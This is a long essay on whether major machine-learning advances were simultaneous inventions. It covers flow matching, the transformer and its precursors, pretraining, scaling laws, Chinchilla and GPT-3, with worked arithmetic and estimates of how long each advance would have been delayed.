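Flow matching is now a common way to generate things other than text. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) credits all three groups and lists leading systems for images, video, speech, other audio, proteins and robotics. *Symmetrical Flow Matching* (2025) extends the method so that one model can generate images, classify them and divide them into labelled regions. *Unified Number-Free Text-to-Motion Generation Via Flow Matching* (2026) uses the straight-line formula to generate human movements from written descriptions. Theoretical work also continues, as in *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026).

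Neither method was important to the development of today's general-purpose language systems. Most of these systems learn to predict the next word or piece of a word, which requires neither a random code nor a path from noise to data. Flow matching in its basic form doesn't suit text, because there is no word halfway between "cat" and "dog". Researchers have adapted it to words and other discrete symbols, but the 2024 guide presents language modelling as a possibility rather than an established use.

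The methods could matter more if AGI depends on robots, or on models that learn by generating video. Even then, a delay to flow matching would probably have made little difference, because diffusion models already did the same job, though less efficiently. In the ImageNet comparison, flow matching needed roughly half as many network runs and produced somewhat better images.

These cases are good evidence that AI researchers often reach the same mathematical idea at the same time. But both ideas took little computing power to test. Kingma and Welling needed only an ordinary processor, and Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden trained their image models on a single GPU. Anyone with the right training and access to recent papers could have tried either method. Far fewer people can attempt an advance that needs an expensive dataset or a very large training run, so the short gaps in these two cases are weak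 evidence of how soon a second group would have made that kind of advance.

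## Attention and the transformer

The transformer is a network design that a team at Google published in June 2017. Nearly all leading language systems now use it, so delaying it would affect the date of AGI more than delaying flow matching or the variational autoencoder. The transformer's main operation, attention, was already common in translation systems, and a group at Facebook had published a different design with the same aim a month earlier.

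### How attention works

A language network represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. Attention updates each word's list with information from other words. The network first multiplies each list by three sets of learned weights to get three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query describes what information would help to interpret the word, the key describes what kind of information the word can supply, and the value is that information.

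Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write the operation as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d)V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of words. The score is the dot product of one word's query and the other's key, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, giving weights that add up to 1. The network then averages the values using these weights.

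Suppose the text is "Anna hurt herself", d is 4, and the network is updating "herself", whose query is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Word | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| hurt | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.090 | (5, 5) |

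The result is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (5, 5) = (7.1, 2.9). Most of it comes from "Anna", the person "herself" refers to.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists. If the entries are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the dot product has a variance of d. Vaswani and colleagues used lists of 64 entries, so without the division a typical score would be about 8 above or below zero. Since e⁸ is nearly 3,000, one word would often get almost all the weight, and the derivatives needed for training would be tiny.

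A transformer layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel with different weights. The standard version had eight heads per layer. A version with only one scored 0.9 points lower on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a machine's translation matches human ones.

### Training without recurrence

Before 2017 the best language systems were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text in order and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises everything so far. The tutorial *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this is slow because the computer needs each hidden state to calculate the next, and backpropagation has to go through the same steps in reverse. Extra processors can't reduce the number of steps, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

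Attention has no such chain, because the scores for one word don't depend on the results for the word before it. The Google team removed recurrence and relied on self-attention, in which the queries, keys and values all come from the same text. During training, the part of the network that writes the output ignores later words by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. The network can therefore predict every word of a training text at the same time. A trained transformer still writes one word at a time.

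The design has two drawbacks. A weighted average takes no account of word order, so the team had to add numbers encoding each word's position. Attention also compares every pair of words, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many scores.

On a standard test of translation from English to German, the large transformer scored 28.4. Google's earlier recurrent system had scored 24.6 with what the team estimated was about the same amount of calculation. A smaller transformer, trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs, scored 27.3, more than any earlier system. On translation from English to French, the smaller model scored 38.1, below the 40.5 of Facebook's design, which had used about 45 times as much calculation. The large transformer beat Facebook's result with 41.8.

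### Earlier forms of attention

Averaging by similarity is much older than neural translation. *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, an online notebook, traces it to E. A. Nadaraya, who in 1964 proposed predicting a new result by averaging known ones, giving more weight to the most similar cases. Geoffrey Watson independently proposed the same method that year, so this ancestor of attention was itself a case of simultaneous invention.

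In 2013 Alex Graves built a recurrent network that wrote out a given text in imitation handwriting. It learned how far to move along the text as it drew, so it selected letters by position rather than content. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced selection by content in 2014. Translation networks of the time compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, which the three suspected was a bottleneck. Their network scored every word of the original sentence against its current state and averaged the most relevant parts. It calculated the scores with a small neural network instead of dot products, and it was still recurrent.

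Self-attention followed in 2016 and early 2017. Vaswani and colleagues cite four papers that used it for tasks such as reading comprehension and summarisation. Three kept a recurrent network, but the fourth, by Ankur Parikh and colleagues in 2016, used self-attention without one to determine whether one sentence follows from another. Parikh's co-authors included Jakob Uszkoreit, who later proposed the transformer, so the paper is an early stage of the same work rather than evidence of a rival.

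### Facebook's convolutional model

Facebook's researchers tried to make training parallel with convolutional networks, the type that AlexNet had used for pictures. *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2016) showed that such a network could process the original sentence almost as well as a very deep recurrent one. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, May 2017) also removed recurrence from the half of the system that produces the translation.

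This model had much in common with the transformer. It trained on all positions at once, added position numbers to each word, used residual connections, and applied dot-product attention to the original sentence in every layer of the half that wrote the output. But it lacked self-attention, so words within one text could affect each other only through filters a few words wide. With five-word filters, each extra layer extends the reach by four words, so connecting the two ends of a 1,000-word text takes 250 layers, compared with one in a transformer.

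Replacing Facebook's filters with attention would have been a small change, but nobody outside Google is known to have made it by June 2017. The Google team cites the Facebook paper but had begun its own project the year before. The two groups probably chose the same goal independently, because both had powerful parallel chips that recurrent networks used inefficiently.

### Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers

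Jürgen Schmidhuber traces part of the transformer to a system he published in the early 1990s, now called a fast weight programmer. It consists of two networks. Training sets the weights of the slow network, which then changes the weights of the fast network as it reads. In modern notation, each new word changes the fast weights W by

W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

and the output is

y_t = W_t q_t

Here q, k and v are the query, key and value, and v_t k_tᵀ is a table of every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the key.

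After this system reads "Anna hurt herself" with the keys and values above, W has the rows (20, 10, 0, 15) and (0, 20, 20, 5). Multiplying W by the query (2, 0, 1, 0) gives (40, 20). Attention without softmax or scaling does the same multiplications in a different order. It uses the dot products directly as weights, which gives 4 × (10, 0) + 2 × (0, 10) + 0 × (5, 5) = (40, 20).

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, calls this a formal equivalence between his system and "linearised" attention, which replaces softmax with a simpler function. Kazuki Irie, another co-author of that paper, gives the full derivation with Gershman in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025). The algebra is correct, and Jimmy Ba and colleagues published the same derivation for a related system in 2016, before the transformer existed.

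However, the equivalence leaves out softmax. In the example, W contains eight numbers however long the text is. At most four keys of four entries can be at right angles to one another, so a fifth must overlap with at least one of them, and looking up one value then also brings back parts of others. A standard transformer stores every key and value separately, and softmax lets it pick out one of them sharply. Irie and Gershman report that plain linear transformers perform much worse than those with softmax.

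The transformer also included much that the 1990s system lacked. In *Five Months in Munich*, an essay on Schmidhuber's claims, akmaier lists multiple heads, normalisation, a training recipe and calculations designed to suit the hardware. The fast weight programmer is therefore a precursor of linear attention, but not an earlier invention of the transformer. Few researchers took it up for decades, and Vaswani and colleagues don't cite it.

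### Ingredients and substitutes

An ingredient is a part that somebody still had to combine with others, while a substitute does the same job by other means.

| Work | Date | What it lacked compared with the transformer | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast weight programmers | Early 1990s | Softmax, multiple heads, a large-scale demonstration | Precursor of a substitute, linear attention |
| Graves | 2013 | Selection by content; parallel training | Ingredient |
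| Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio | 2014 | Self-attention; parallel training | Ingredient |
| Parikh and colleagues | 2016 | A general design that could also write text | Ingredient, with an author in common |
| Facebook's convolutional model | May 2017 | Self-attention | Substitute |

None of these is the same invention. The transformer was a multiple if it is described as a translation network with attention that trains on all positions at once, and Facebook was a month ahead. But later researchers adopted something more specific, a stack of self-attention layers without recurrence or convolution, and by that description the transformer was a singleton. The narrower description is more useful for judging the architecture's influence, and the broader one for asking whether language systems could have advanced without it.

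### How the Google team got there

Uszkoreit has said he began thinking about self-attention around 2014. After the 2016 paper, his co-authors preferred to use the method in Google's products, and he looked for other people to develop it further. Over lunch that year, he suggested it to Illia Polosukhin, who needed a faster way to answer search questions, and Polosukhin brought in Ashish Vaswani. Their early translation model matched the best alternatives to long short-term memory (LSTM), the leading recurrent design, but was no better than LSTM itself.

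Noam Shazeer joined the team in 2017 after overhearing colleagues in a corridor. He wrote his own version of the code, and the results improved sharply. Llion Jones, a co-author, told a 2024 NVIDIA panel that the team then began removing parts to see how much worse the model would get, and to their surprise it got better. Aidan Gomez, the team's intern, remembers them rapidly trying every combination of parts by trial and error.

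These stories suggest that the timing of the transformer's invention depended partly on luck. If Shazeer had taken another corridor, the project might have only matched existing systems and attracted little attention. According to VentureBeat, Jones also credits the freedom to work on the idea without pressure from managers, which not every laboratory would have offered. In *You Could've Invented Transformers*, Gwern proposes a tutorial that would derive the design from simpler language models. Such a tutorial could make each step look natural, but its writer would already know which of the team's many experiments had worked.

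The reasons to look for an alternative to recurrent networks, however, were widely shared. Shazeer told The Batch's *AI Transformed* that when a chip multiplies one list of numbers by a table of weights, it spends 99 per cent of the time reading the weights from memory. Processing many lists at once solves this, and a transformer can do so with all the words in a text. Anyone who trained large recurrent networks on modern chips had the same problem.

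Jones now calls the transformer an "engineering breakthrough" rather than an architectural one. *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), Stellar Moments' write-up of a talk in Munich, reports his view that recurrent networks would work just as well if they could scale as effectively. He says processing a thousand words at once gives a thousandfold speedup. That is a best case, because a recurrent network can also make full use of a chip by processing many separate texts in parallel, until it runs out of memory. Matching the transformer's scaling would also be a large improvement for recurrent networks, since Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the later gain in training efficiency to the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

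### Which world without transformers?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, wrote in an online discussion of the transformer's importance that what would have happened without it depends on what other researchers would have done and how well that would have worked. He rejected the idea that one could see the answer "by simply looking".

Christiano then asked which alternative history the other person had in mind, such as one where Bahdanau's form of attention appeared in 2014 and nobody took it up, or one where translation systems used it widely but nobody thought of applying attention within a single text. He pointed out that LSTMs with attention were already popular by 2017. He accepted that the other person might be right about the consequences of some of these histories, but he was less interested in ones he found implausible. He preferred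 to judge transformers by their actual impact, which he called large.

His question changes the estimate considerably. Removing only the eight authors' 2017 work leaves Bahdanau's attention, three self-attention papers from other groups and Facebook's model in place. Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher at Salesforce were especially close, having co-written one of the self-attention papers and also the Quasi-RNN, a 2016 design that did most of its computation in parallel. For nobody to think of self-attention for ten years, all these people would have had to miss an obvious next step.

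### State-space models and hybrid attention

Later research gives some idea of how far other designs could have replaced the transformer. One family, state-space models, keeps a running state as recurrent networks do but makes it easier to calculate:

s_t = r_t s_{t−1} + i_t x_t

Here x is the input, s is the state, r controls how much of the old state to keep and i controls how much of the input to add. In an LSTM these controls depend on the previous state, so the computer has to wait for it. In the simplified version they depend only on the input, and two steps combine into one of the same form:

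s_2 = r_2 r_1 s_0 + (r_2 i_1 x_1 + i_2 x_2)

The computer can combine all neighbouring pairs at once, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A text of 1,024 words takes about ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps.

The best-known of these models is Mamba, from 2023. Irie and Gershman describe it as an LSTM reduced to its memory cell, and note that similar models had been proposed before, including the Quasi-RNN and the Simple Recurrent Unit of 2018. Mamba mainly added an efficient program for modern GPUs. The Quasi-RNN is good evidence that the basic idea didn't need the transformer, because it came before the transformer and was designed to improve on LSTM.

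Newer designs come closer to fast weight programmers. Mamba2 uses the same update as the 1990s system, except that it shrinks the old weights a little at each step. Gated DeltaNet also checks what the memory already returns for a key and writes only the correction, which reduces interference between entries. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025, used Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and ordinary attention in the fourth. Moonshot's Kimi Linear adopted the same ratio a month later, with a refined version of Gated DeltaNet.

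These hybrids show that most of a strong language model's layers can do without softmax attention, but not that all of them can, since their designers kept some of it for recalling exact details from long texts. The hybrids are also poor evidence about a world without transformers, because they use queries, keys and values and take much of their training recipe from transformer research. The designers of the linear transformer in 2020 started from softmax attention and looked for a more efficient version. Without softmax attention to imitate and measure against, they might not have known what to aim for.

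The transformer's success may also have kept people away from other designs. In the talk that VentureBeat reported, Jones said more people would be looking for something better if the current technology were worse. Without transformers, some of the effort spent improving them would have gone into convolutional networks and simplified recurrent networks. At the NVIDIA panel, Shazeer compared recurrent networks to steam engines, which he thought could have powered the whole industrial revolution, though painfully.

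### How long the transformer would have waited

If the Google team had worked on something else in 2017, an equivalent design would probably have appeared six months to three years later, most likely after about a year and a half. The shorter estimate assumes that the Facebook or Salesforce group combined parallel training with self-attention soon afterwards. The longer one allows for a rival whose first version, like Google's, was no better than existing systems, and who had no one like Shazeer to improve it. Many researchers in 2017 were also still refining recurrent networks. In *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog that August, Uszkoreit (2017) placed these networks at the core of the leading approaches to language.

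Researchers would probably have adopted a good version quickly once it existed. Translation had public tests that let them compare results, as image recognition had with ImageNet. OpenAI and Google both built new language models on the transformer within about a year of its publication.

Progress in language systems would not have stopped in the meantime. In the 2017 comparisons, Facebook's convolutional design used roughly three to seven times as much computation as a transformer and scored one to two points lower. If the price of computing halves every two years, a laboratory with a fixed budget could afford the extra computation after about three to six years, and one willing to spend more could have it at once. The disadvantage would have grown with longer texts, because convolution needs many more layers to connect distant words. Substitutes could therefore have shortened the delay in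 reaching useful language models, but probably couldn't have removed it.

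## Scaling laws and the decision to train GPT-3

By early 2018 researchers could use the transformer to train large language models efficiently, but few thought it worth spending millions of dollars on one. OpenAI spent that much in 2020 on GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Although several groups had contributed the ideas behind GPT-3, only OpenAI paid for a model of that size.

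### Pretraining in 2018

Pretraining means training a network on raw text before training it for any particular task. The network usually learns to predict the next word, which needs no human labels because the text already contains the answers. Researchers then fine-tune the network by training it further on a smaller labelled set, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le at Google proposed this sequence in 2015, but their method needed millions of documents like those in the final task.

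In January 2018, a method called ULMFiT removed much of that obstacle. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) pretrained an LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it a layer at a time so that it kept what it had learned. With 100 labelled film reviews and 50,000 unlabelled ones, the model matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews. They concluded that people had long had the idea of fine-tuning a language model but hadn't known how to do it effectively.

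*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) followed in February and introduced ELMo. It pretrained LSTMs to read text in both directions, kept the LSTMs' weights fixed, and fed their internal values into a separate network for each task. ELMo set new records on six tasks. One of these results was on a public leaderboard by 17 November 2017, so the work was well advanced before ULMFiT appeared.

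OpenAI published the first GPT in June. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a transformer, pretrained it on more than 7,000 unpublished books and fine-tuned the whole network. The model beat the previous best results on nine of twelve datasets. In October Google published BERT, which learned to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas GPT used only the text before each word. BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with GPT's 72.8.

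These groups mostly knew of one another's work. Peters and colleagues discuss Dai and Le's method but not ULMFiT in their review of earlier research, and the May 2018 version of the ULMFiT paper cites ELMo. Radford and colleagues cite both ULMFiT and ELMo, and describe ULMFiT and Dai and Le's method as the closest to their own. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) cite all three earlier 2018 papers in *BERT*, and made their smaller model the same size as GPT so the two could be compared. ULMFiT and ELMo were therefore probably developed in parallel from a common source, while GPT and BERT were successors.

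The four months between GPT and BERT are the time a follower took to respond, but Google also had its own route to pretraining through Kenton Lee, who co-wrote both the ELMo and BERT papers. Without GPT, somebody would probably have pretrained a transformer within a year, and perhaps by the time BERT came out.

### How a scaling law works

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a network's error from its size, its training data or its training compute. It usually takes the form of a power law:

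error = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the quantity that grows, such as compute, and researchers fit the constants a and b to their measurements. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the error by 10^(−b), whatever the starting point.

For a language model the error is usually the loss. If the model gave probability p to the piece of text that actually came next, its loss on that piece is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. Gwern quotes the formula that OpenAI fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller versions:

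loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is compute, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day, and training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them. Since 10^(−0.048) is about 0.895, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 10.5 per cent.

| Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the correct next piece |
|---|---|---|
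| 364 | 1.94 | 14% |
| 3,640 (GPT-3) | 1.73 | 18% |
| 36,400 | 1.55 | 21% |
| 3,640,000 | 1.24 | 29% |

The last column is e^(−loss), which is the geometric average of p. Halving the loss would take about 1.9 million times the compute. The formula must fail eventually, because no model can predict a writer's next word with certainty.

Small drops in the loss can still reflect useful abilities. In an example from Gwern, a model has to choose between "she" and "he" in a sentence about Janelle eating some ice cream because she likes sweet things. Always choosing the right pronoun instead of guessing would lower the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

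### Who discovered the scaling laws

Theorists had predicted since at least the early 1990s that error should fall as a power of the amount of data, usually with the exponent b equal to 0.5 or 1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested this at Baidu, the Chinese search company. They trained networks for translation, word and character prediction, image recognition and speech recognition on larger and larger portions of a dataset, and searched for the best model for each portion. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, spread over many chips.

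Error followed a power law in every area, but it fell more slowly than most theories predicted. For word prediction b was about 0.066, so ten times the data cut the loss by 14 per cent. For speech recognition b was about 0.3, so the same increase halved the error. Two quite different recurrent designs had almost the same value of b for word prediction. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design lowers the whole curve but doesn't make it steeper. They also found that the best word-prediction model was about five times as large when it had ten times as much text.

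Baidu's researchers recommended using these curves to estimate how much data and computing power a model would need to reach a given accuracy. They had thus published an argument for larger models, supported by measurements, more than two years before GPT-3.

Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined data and model size in one formula. Leaving out an adjustment for very small networks and datasets, it is

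error = a × n^(−α) + b × m^(−β) + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and c is the error that remains however large both become. The formula explains why enlarging only one of them eventually stops helping. If the data term is 0.4, the model term 0.1 and c is 0.2, the error is 0.7, and even an infinitely large model would only reduce it to 0.6.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula on six image datasets and three text datasets. On two of the larger ones, they used models with up to a sixteenth of the parameters, trained on up to an eighth of the data, to predict the error of the full-sized models. Their predictions were off by less than 5 per cent on average. They call the Baidu study the most relevant earlier work, but note that it needed a lot of computation to find the best model at each scale.

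Four months later, OpenAI's Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's loss follows power laws in model size, data and compute. Some of these trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. The network's depth and width mattered little. They also concluded that the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of text and stop well before it has learned all it can.

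Kaplan and colleagues cite both earlier studies, so OpenAI's result was not independent of them. Dario Amodei, one of Kaplan's co-authors, had also worked at Baidu, where he was first author of a speech recognition paper that Hestness and colleagues cite as an early example of a power law. The formula that combines data and model size is a better candidate for a multiple, because OpenAI's work may have been well under way when Rosenfeld and colleagues published theirs.

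A clearer case of rediscovery involves a theory of how error falls with model size. *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) reports that a 2020 paper, whose authors didn't know of the early theoretical work, confirmed the predicted law by experiment and extended it.

Recent theory suggests that other groups would have found much the same slopes. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how quickly a language model improves with more data from two properties of text: how fast the statistical link between two words weakens as they get further apart, and how much easier the next word becomes to predict with more of the preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable constants and closely matches measurements for two types of transformer on two collections of text. If the slope depends mainly on the language, anyone with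 enough computing power could have measured it. Baidu had already done so for recurrent networks.

### The Chinchilla correction

OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text turned out to be wrong. Training a transformer takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must therefore train on less text. Under OpenAI's rule, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text.

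In March 2022 DeepMind, a laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published a study of more than 400 training runs. DeepMind concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. It checked this by comparing two models trained with similar amounts of compute. Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, did better on nearly every test than Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens.

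Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter and GPT-3 fewer than two. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's compute could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which would probably have performed better. Several other laboratories also trained very large models on about 300 billion tokens. Large language models may have been inevitable, but their extreme parameter counts between 2020 and 2022 were due in good part to one group's mistaken estimate.

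### GPT-3 and the models that followed

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Its main novelty was its size. The design was almost the same as GPT-2's, but it had 117 times as many parameters, and Gwern puts the cost of training at about $5 million. GPT-3 could translate, do arithmetic or unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training.

The table lists some of the largest dense language models up to early 2022. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a sparse one uses only some of them, so their parameter counts aren't comparable.

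| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Announced or published | Begun before GPT-3 was public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 | February 2019 | Yes |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 | August 2019 | Yes |
| T5 | Google | 11 | October 2019 | Yes |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 | February 2020 | Yes |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | May 2020 | Yes |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | 200 | April 2021 | No sign of it |
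| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | August 2021 | No sign of it |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | October 2021 | No, but it built on both companies' earlier models |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | December 2021 | No sign of it; training ran in late 2020 |
| LaMDA | Google | 137 | January 2022 | Its much smaller predecessor, Meena, was |
| PaLM | Google | 540 | April 2022 | No sign of it |

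Companies rarely say when they approved a project, so a lack of evidence that a rival had approved a similar model does not prove that none had. Even so, the dates suggest that no rival was close to finishing one in May 2020. A company already training such a model would have had good reason to announce it soon afterwards, as independent inventors usually do, but eleven months passed before another dense model of that size appeared.

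Publication dates can exaggerate the lag. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, about six months after GPT-3 became public, but kept it private for another year. Six months is long enough to copy a published design, assemble the data and book the computers, so DeepMind could plausibly have been following GPT-3. Gopher's timing therefore doesn't show that DeepMind would have trained the same model without GPT-3's example.

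### Gwern's case that rivals lacked conviction

Gwern believes that OpenAI's rivals lacked only the conviction that scaling would work. Google and DeepMind had the researchers, the chips and far more money. By OpenAI's estimate, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, AlphaGo Zero, had already used about half as much compute as GPT-3 needed. The five million dollars it took to train GPT-3 was a lot for a machine learning experiment but little for a large company.

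He attributes each laboratory's inaction to its view of how AI would advance. Google Brain, Google's main AI research group at the time, wanted results that it could soon put into products such as Google Translate. DeepMind expected to reach AGI by finding the right algorithm for each of the brain's functions, and would spend heavily only once it had a promising one. OpenAI's leaders thought that simple networks would become more capable if they were made large enough. OpenAI also had less to lose, because it couldn't afford to compete with DeepMind by taking the same approach.

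In a passage Gwern quotes, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of the AlexNet paper, similarly said that deep learning had needed data, compute and then "conviction" that combining them with existing methods would work. AlexNet is an earlier example, because affordable chips had been available for some time before anyone ran the decisive experiment.

The reaction to GPT-3 supports this account. Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a follow-up from May 2022, that many people dismissed the paper as disappointing and its cost as a waste. In October 2020, five months after the announcement, he could still find no dense model besides GPT-3 that was larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model. He himself had expected returns to start diminishing at around 100 billion parameters.

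But these are an outsider's judgements about what several companies believed, based largely on their publications and researchers' public comments, which don't show what executives were discussing in private or how far a small team might have got. Preparing a large training run also takes time, as it did for Gopher, and this explains part of the five-month silence.

### Whether GPT-3 came one or two years early

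A critic of this view plotted past progress on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that researchers use to compare language models. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but the critic estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same score one or two years later without OpenAI.

Gwern points out that scores on such tests gave little indication of how flexible GPT-3 would be. This is a good objection to measuring GPT-3's importance by the trend, but a weaker objection to using the trend to estimate when a similar model would have appeared. If new abilities appear as the loss falls, a rival's model with the same loss would probably have had similar abilities, whether or not its designers expected them.

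Loss also fell less than his essay suggests. He writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. With natural logarithms for both, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter.

A more serious weakness of the estimate is that it assumes other groups would have been willing to pay for progress to continue at its usual pace, which is the point in dispute. A trend continues only if somebody takes the next step, and part of this trend was OpenAI's own work, including GPT-2.

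Defenders of the estimate reply that models were growing anyway. Nvidia and Microsoft had built their large models partly to demonstrate their own chips and training software, without any theory that size leads to AGI. Larger models gave better results, so companies had a commercial reason to keep making them larger.

Parameter counts give a rough estimate of how much later somebody else would have trained a model as large as GPT-3. Between February 2019 and February 2020, the largest dense model grew just over elevenfold, from 1.5 to 17 billion parameters. At that pace, somebody would have reached 175 billion in early 2021, about eight months after GPT-3. If the largest model had only doubled in size each year, it would have taken until mid-2023, about three years after GPT-3. The slower pace deserves some weight because the early growth was cheap. A company could train a 17-billion-parameter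 model as a side project, but not one ten times larger.

### How the forecasts have fared

Gwern was right in 2020 on the main technical question, which was whether larger training runs would keep producing better models. The returns did not collapse soon after GPT-3, although many researchers had expected them to. He also asked whether people would soon be discussing a far larger system that combined text, images, video and robotics with planning, and in 2025 he noted, "Roughly, yes". He had to revise his suggestion that models would grow to trillions of parameters after Chinchilla showed that much of the money was better spent on training with more text. In 2022 he predicted that PaLM's 540 billion parameters would be the peak for dense models.

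He was less accurate in predicting how rival companies would behave. In 2020 he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race, and expected OpenAI's competitors to hold back until it was too late. Two years later, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that both Google Brain and DeepMind were prioritising scale. Google later merged the two laboratories and had them build Gemini, which now competes directly with OpenAI's models.

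The 2022 essay contained another forecast of this kind, that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to powerful models. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its popularity pushed competitors to release their own. Gwern now calls that forecast his most important wrong prediction.

These mistakes don't refute his explanation of why OpenAI was first. Rivals changed course after seeing GPT-3 and ChatGPT succeed, when they no longer needed the same conviction. He had quoted Norbert Wiener's remark that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built. But how quickly they changed suggests that their philosophies were less fixed than he thought, and that a smaller success by somebody else might also have persuaded them.

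### Having an idea and paying for it

Evidence about simultaneous invention mostly concerns people who had the same idea or got the same result. It applies fairly well to the scaling laws, a regularity that any well-equipped group could measure. It applies less well to GPT-3, because thinking of training a larger model took no special insight. Whether another organisation would have trained a similar model depends on how many could afford to and how likely each was to approve the spending.

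Suppose that eight organisations can pay for a model like GPT-3. One strongly believes in scale and has a 50 per cent chance of training one in a given year, while each of the others has a 2 per cent chance. The chance that at least one organisation trains such a model is 57 per cent a year. Without the believer, it falls to 13 per cent, and the average wait rises from under two years to nearly eight. Anyone who counted only the organisations with enough money would expect almost no delay, because the number falls only from eight to seven.

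Those percentages are invented, and the real chances would have risen over time as computing became cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a company willing to spend only $500,000 would have had to wait more than six years to afford GPT-3's training run. Better training methods would have shortened the wait, and so would evidence from slightly smaller models that the scaling law still held.

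Past spending is therefore a better guide to whether another lab would have trained a model like GPT-3 than the number of people who had the idea. DeepMind had paid for AlphaGo Zero, so it could approve a project of this size when it believed in the method. Microsoft, Nvidia and Google had each built a larger language model than GPT-2 within a year, which shows that their budgets were rising. None had yet made a tenfold jump based on a predicted curve, although Baidu's researchers had published such curves in 2017.

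If OpenAI had still published GPT-2 and its scaling laws but decided against training GPT-3, a comparable model would probably have come one to three years later, most likely about two. The delay would have been closer to one year if Microsoft, Nvidia or Google had kept enlarging its models at nearly the 2019 pace, and closer to three if each had waited for a smaller model to earn money before paying for a larger one.

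## Reasoning models, September 2024 to January 2025

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Within about four months, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot AI had all released their own, with DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 coming out on the same day. All four companies had seen OpenAI's results first, so the close release dates don't establish simultaneous invention.

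### Rewarding correct answers

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Most tasks are questions with checkable answers, and the program scores the result without grading the steps that led to it. For mathematics, it compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for programming, it runs the model's code on test cases.

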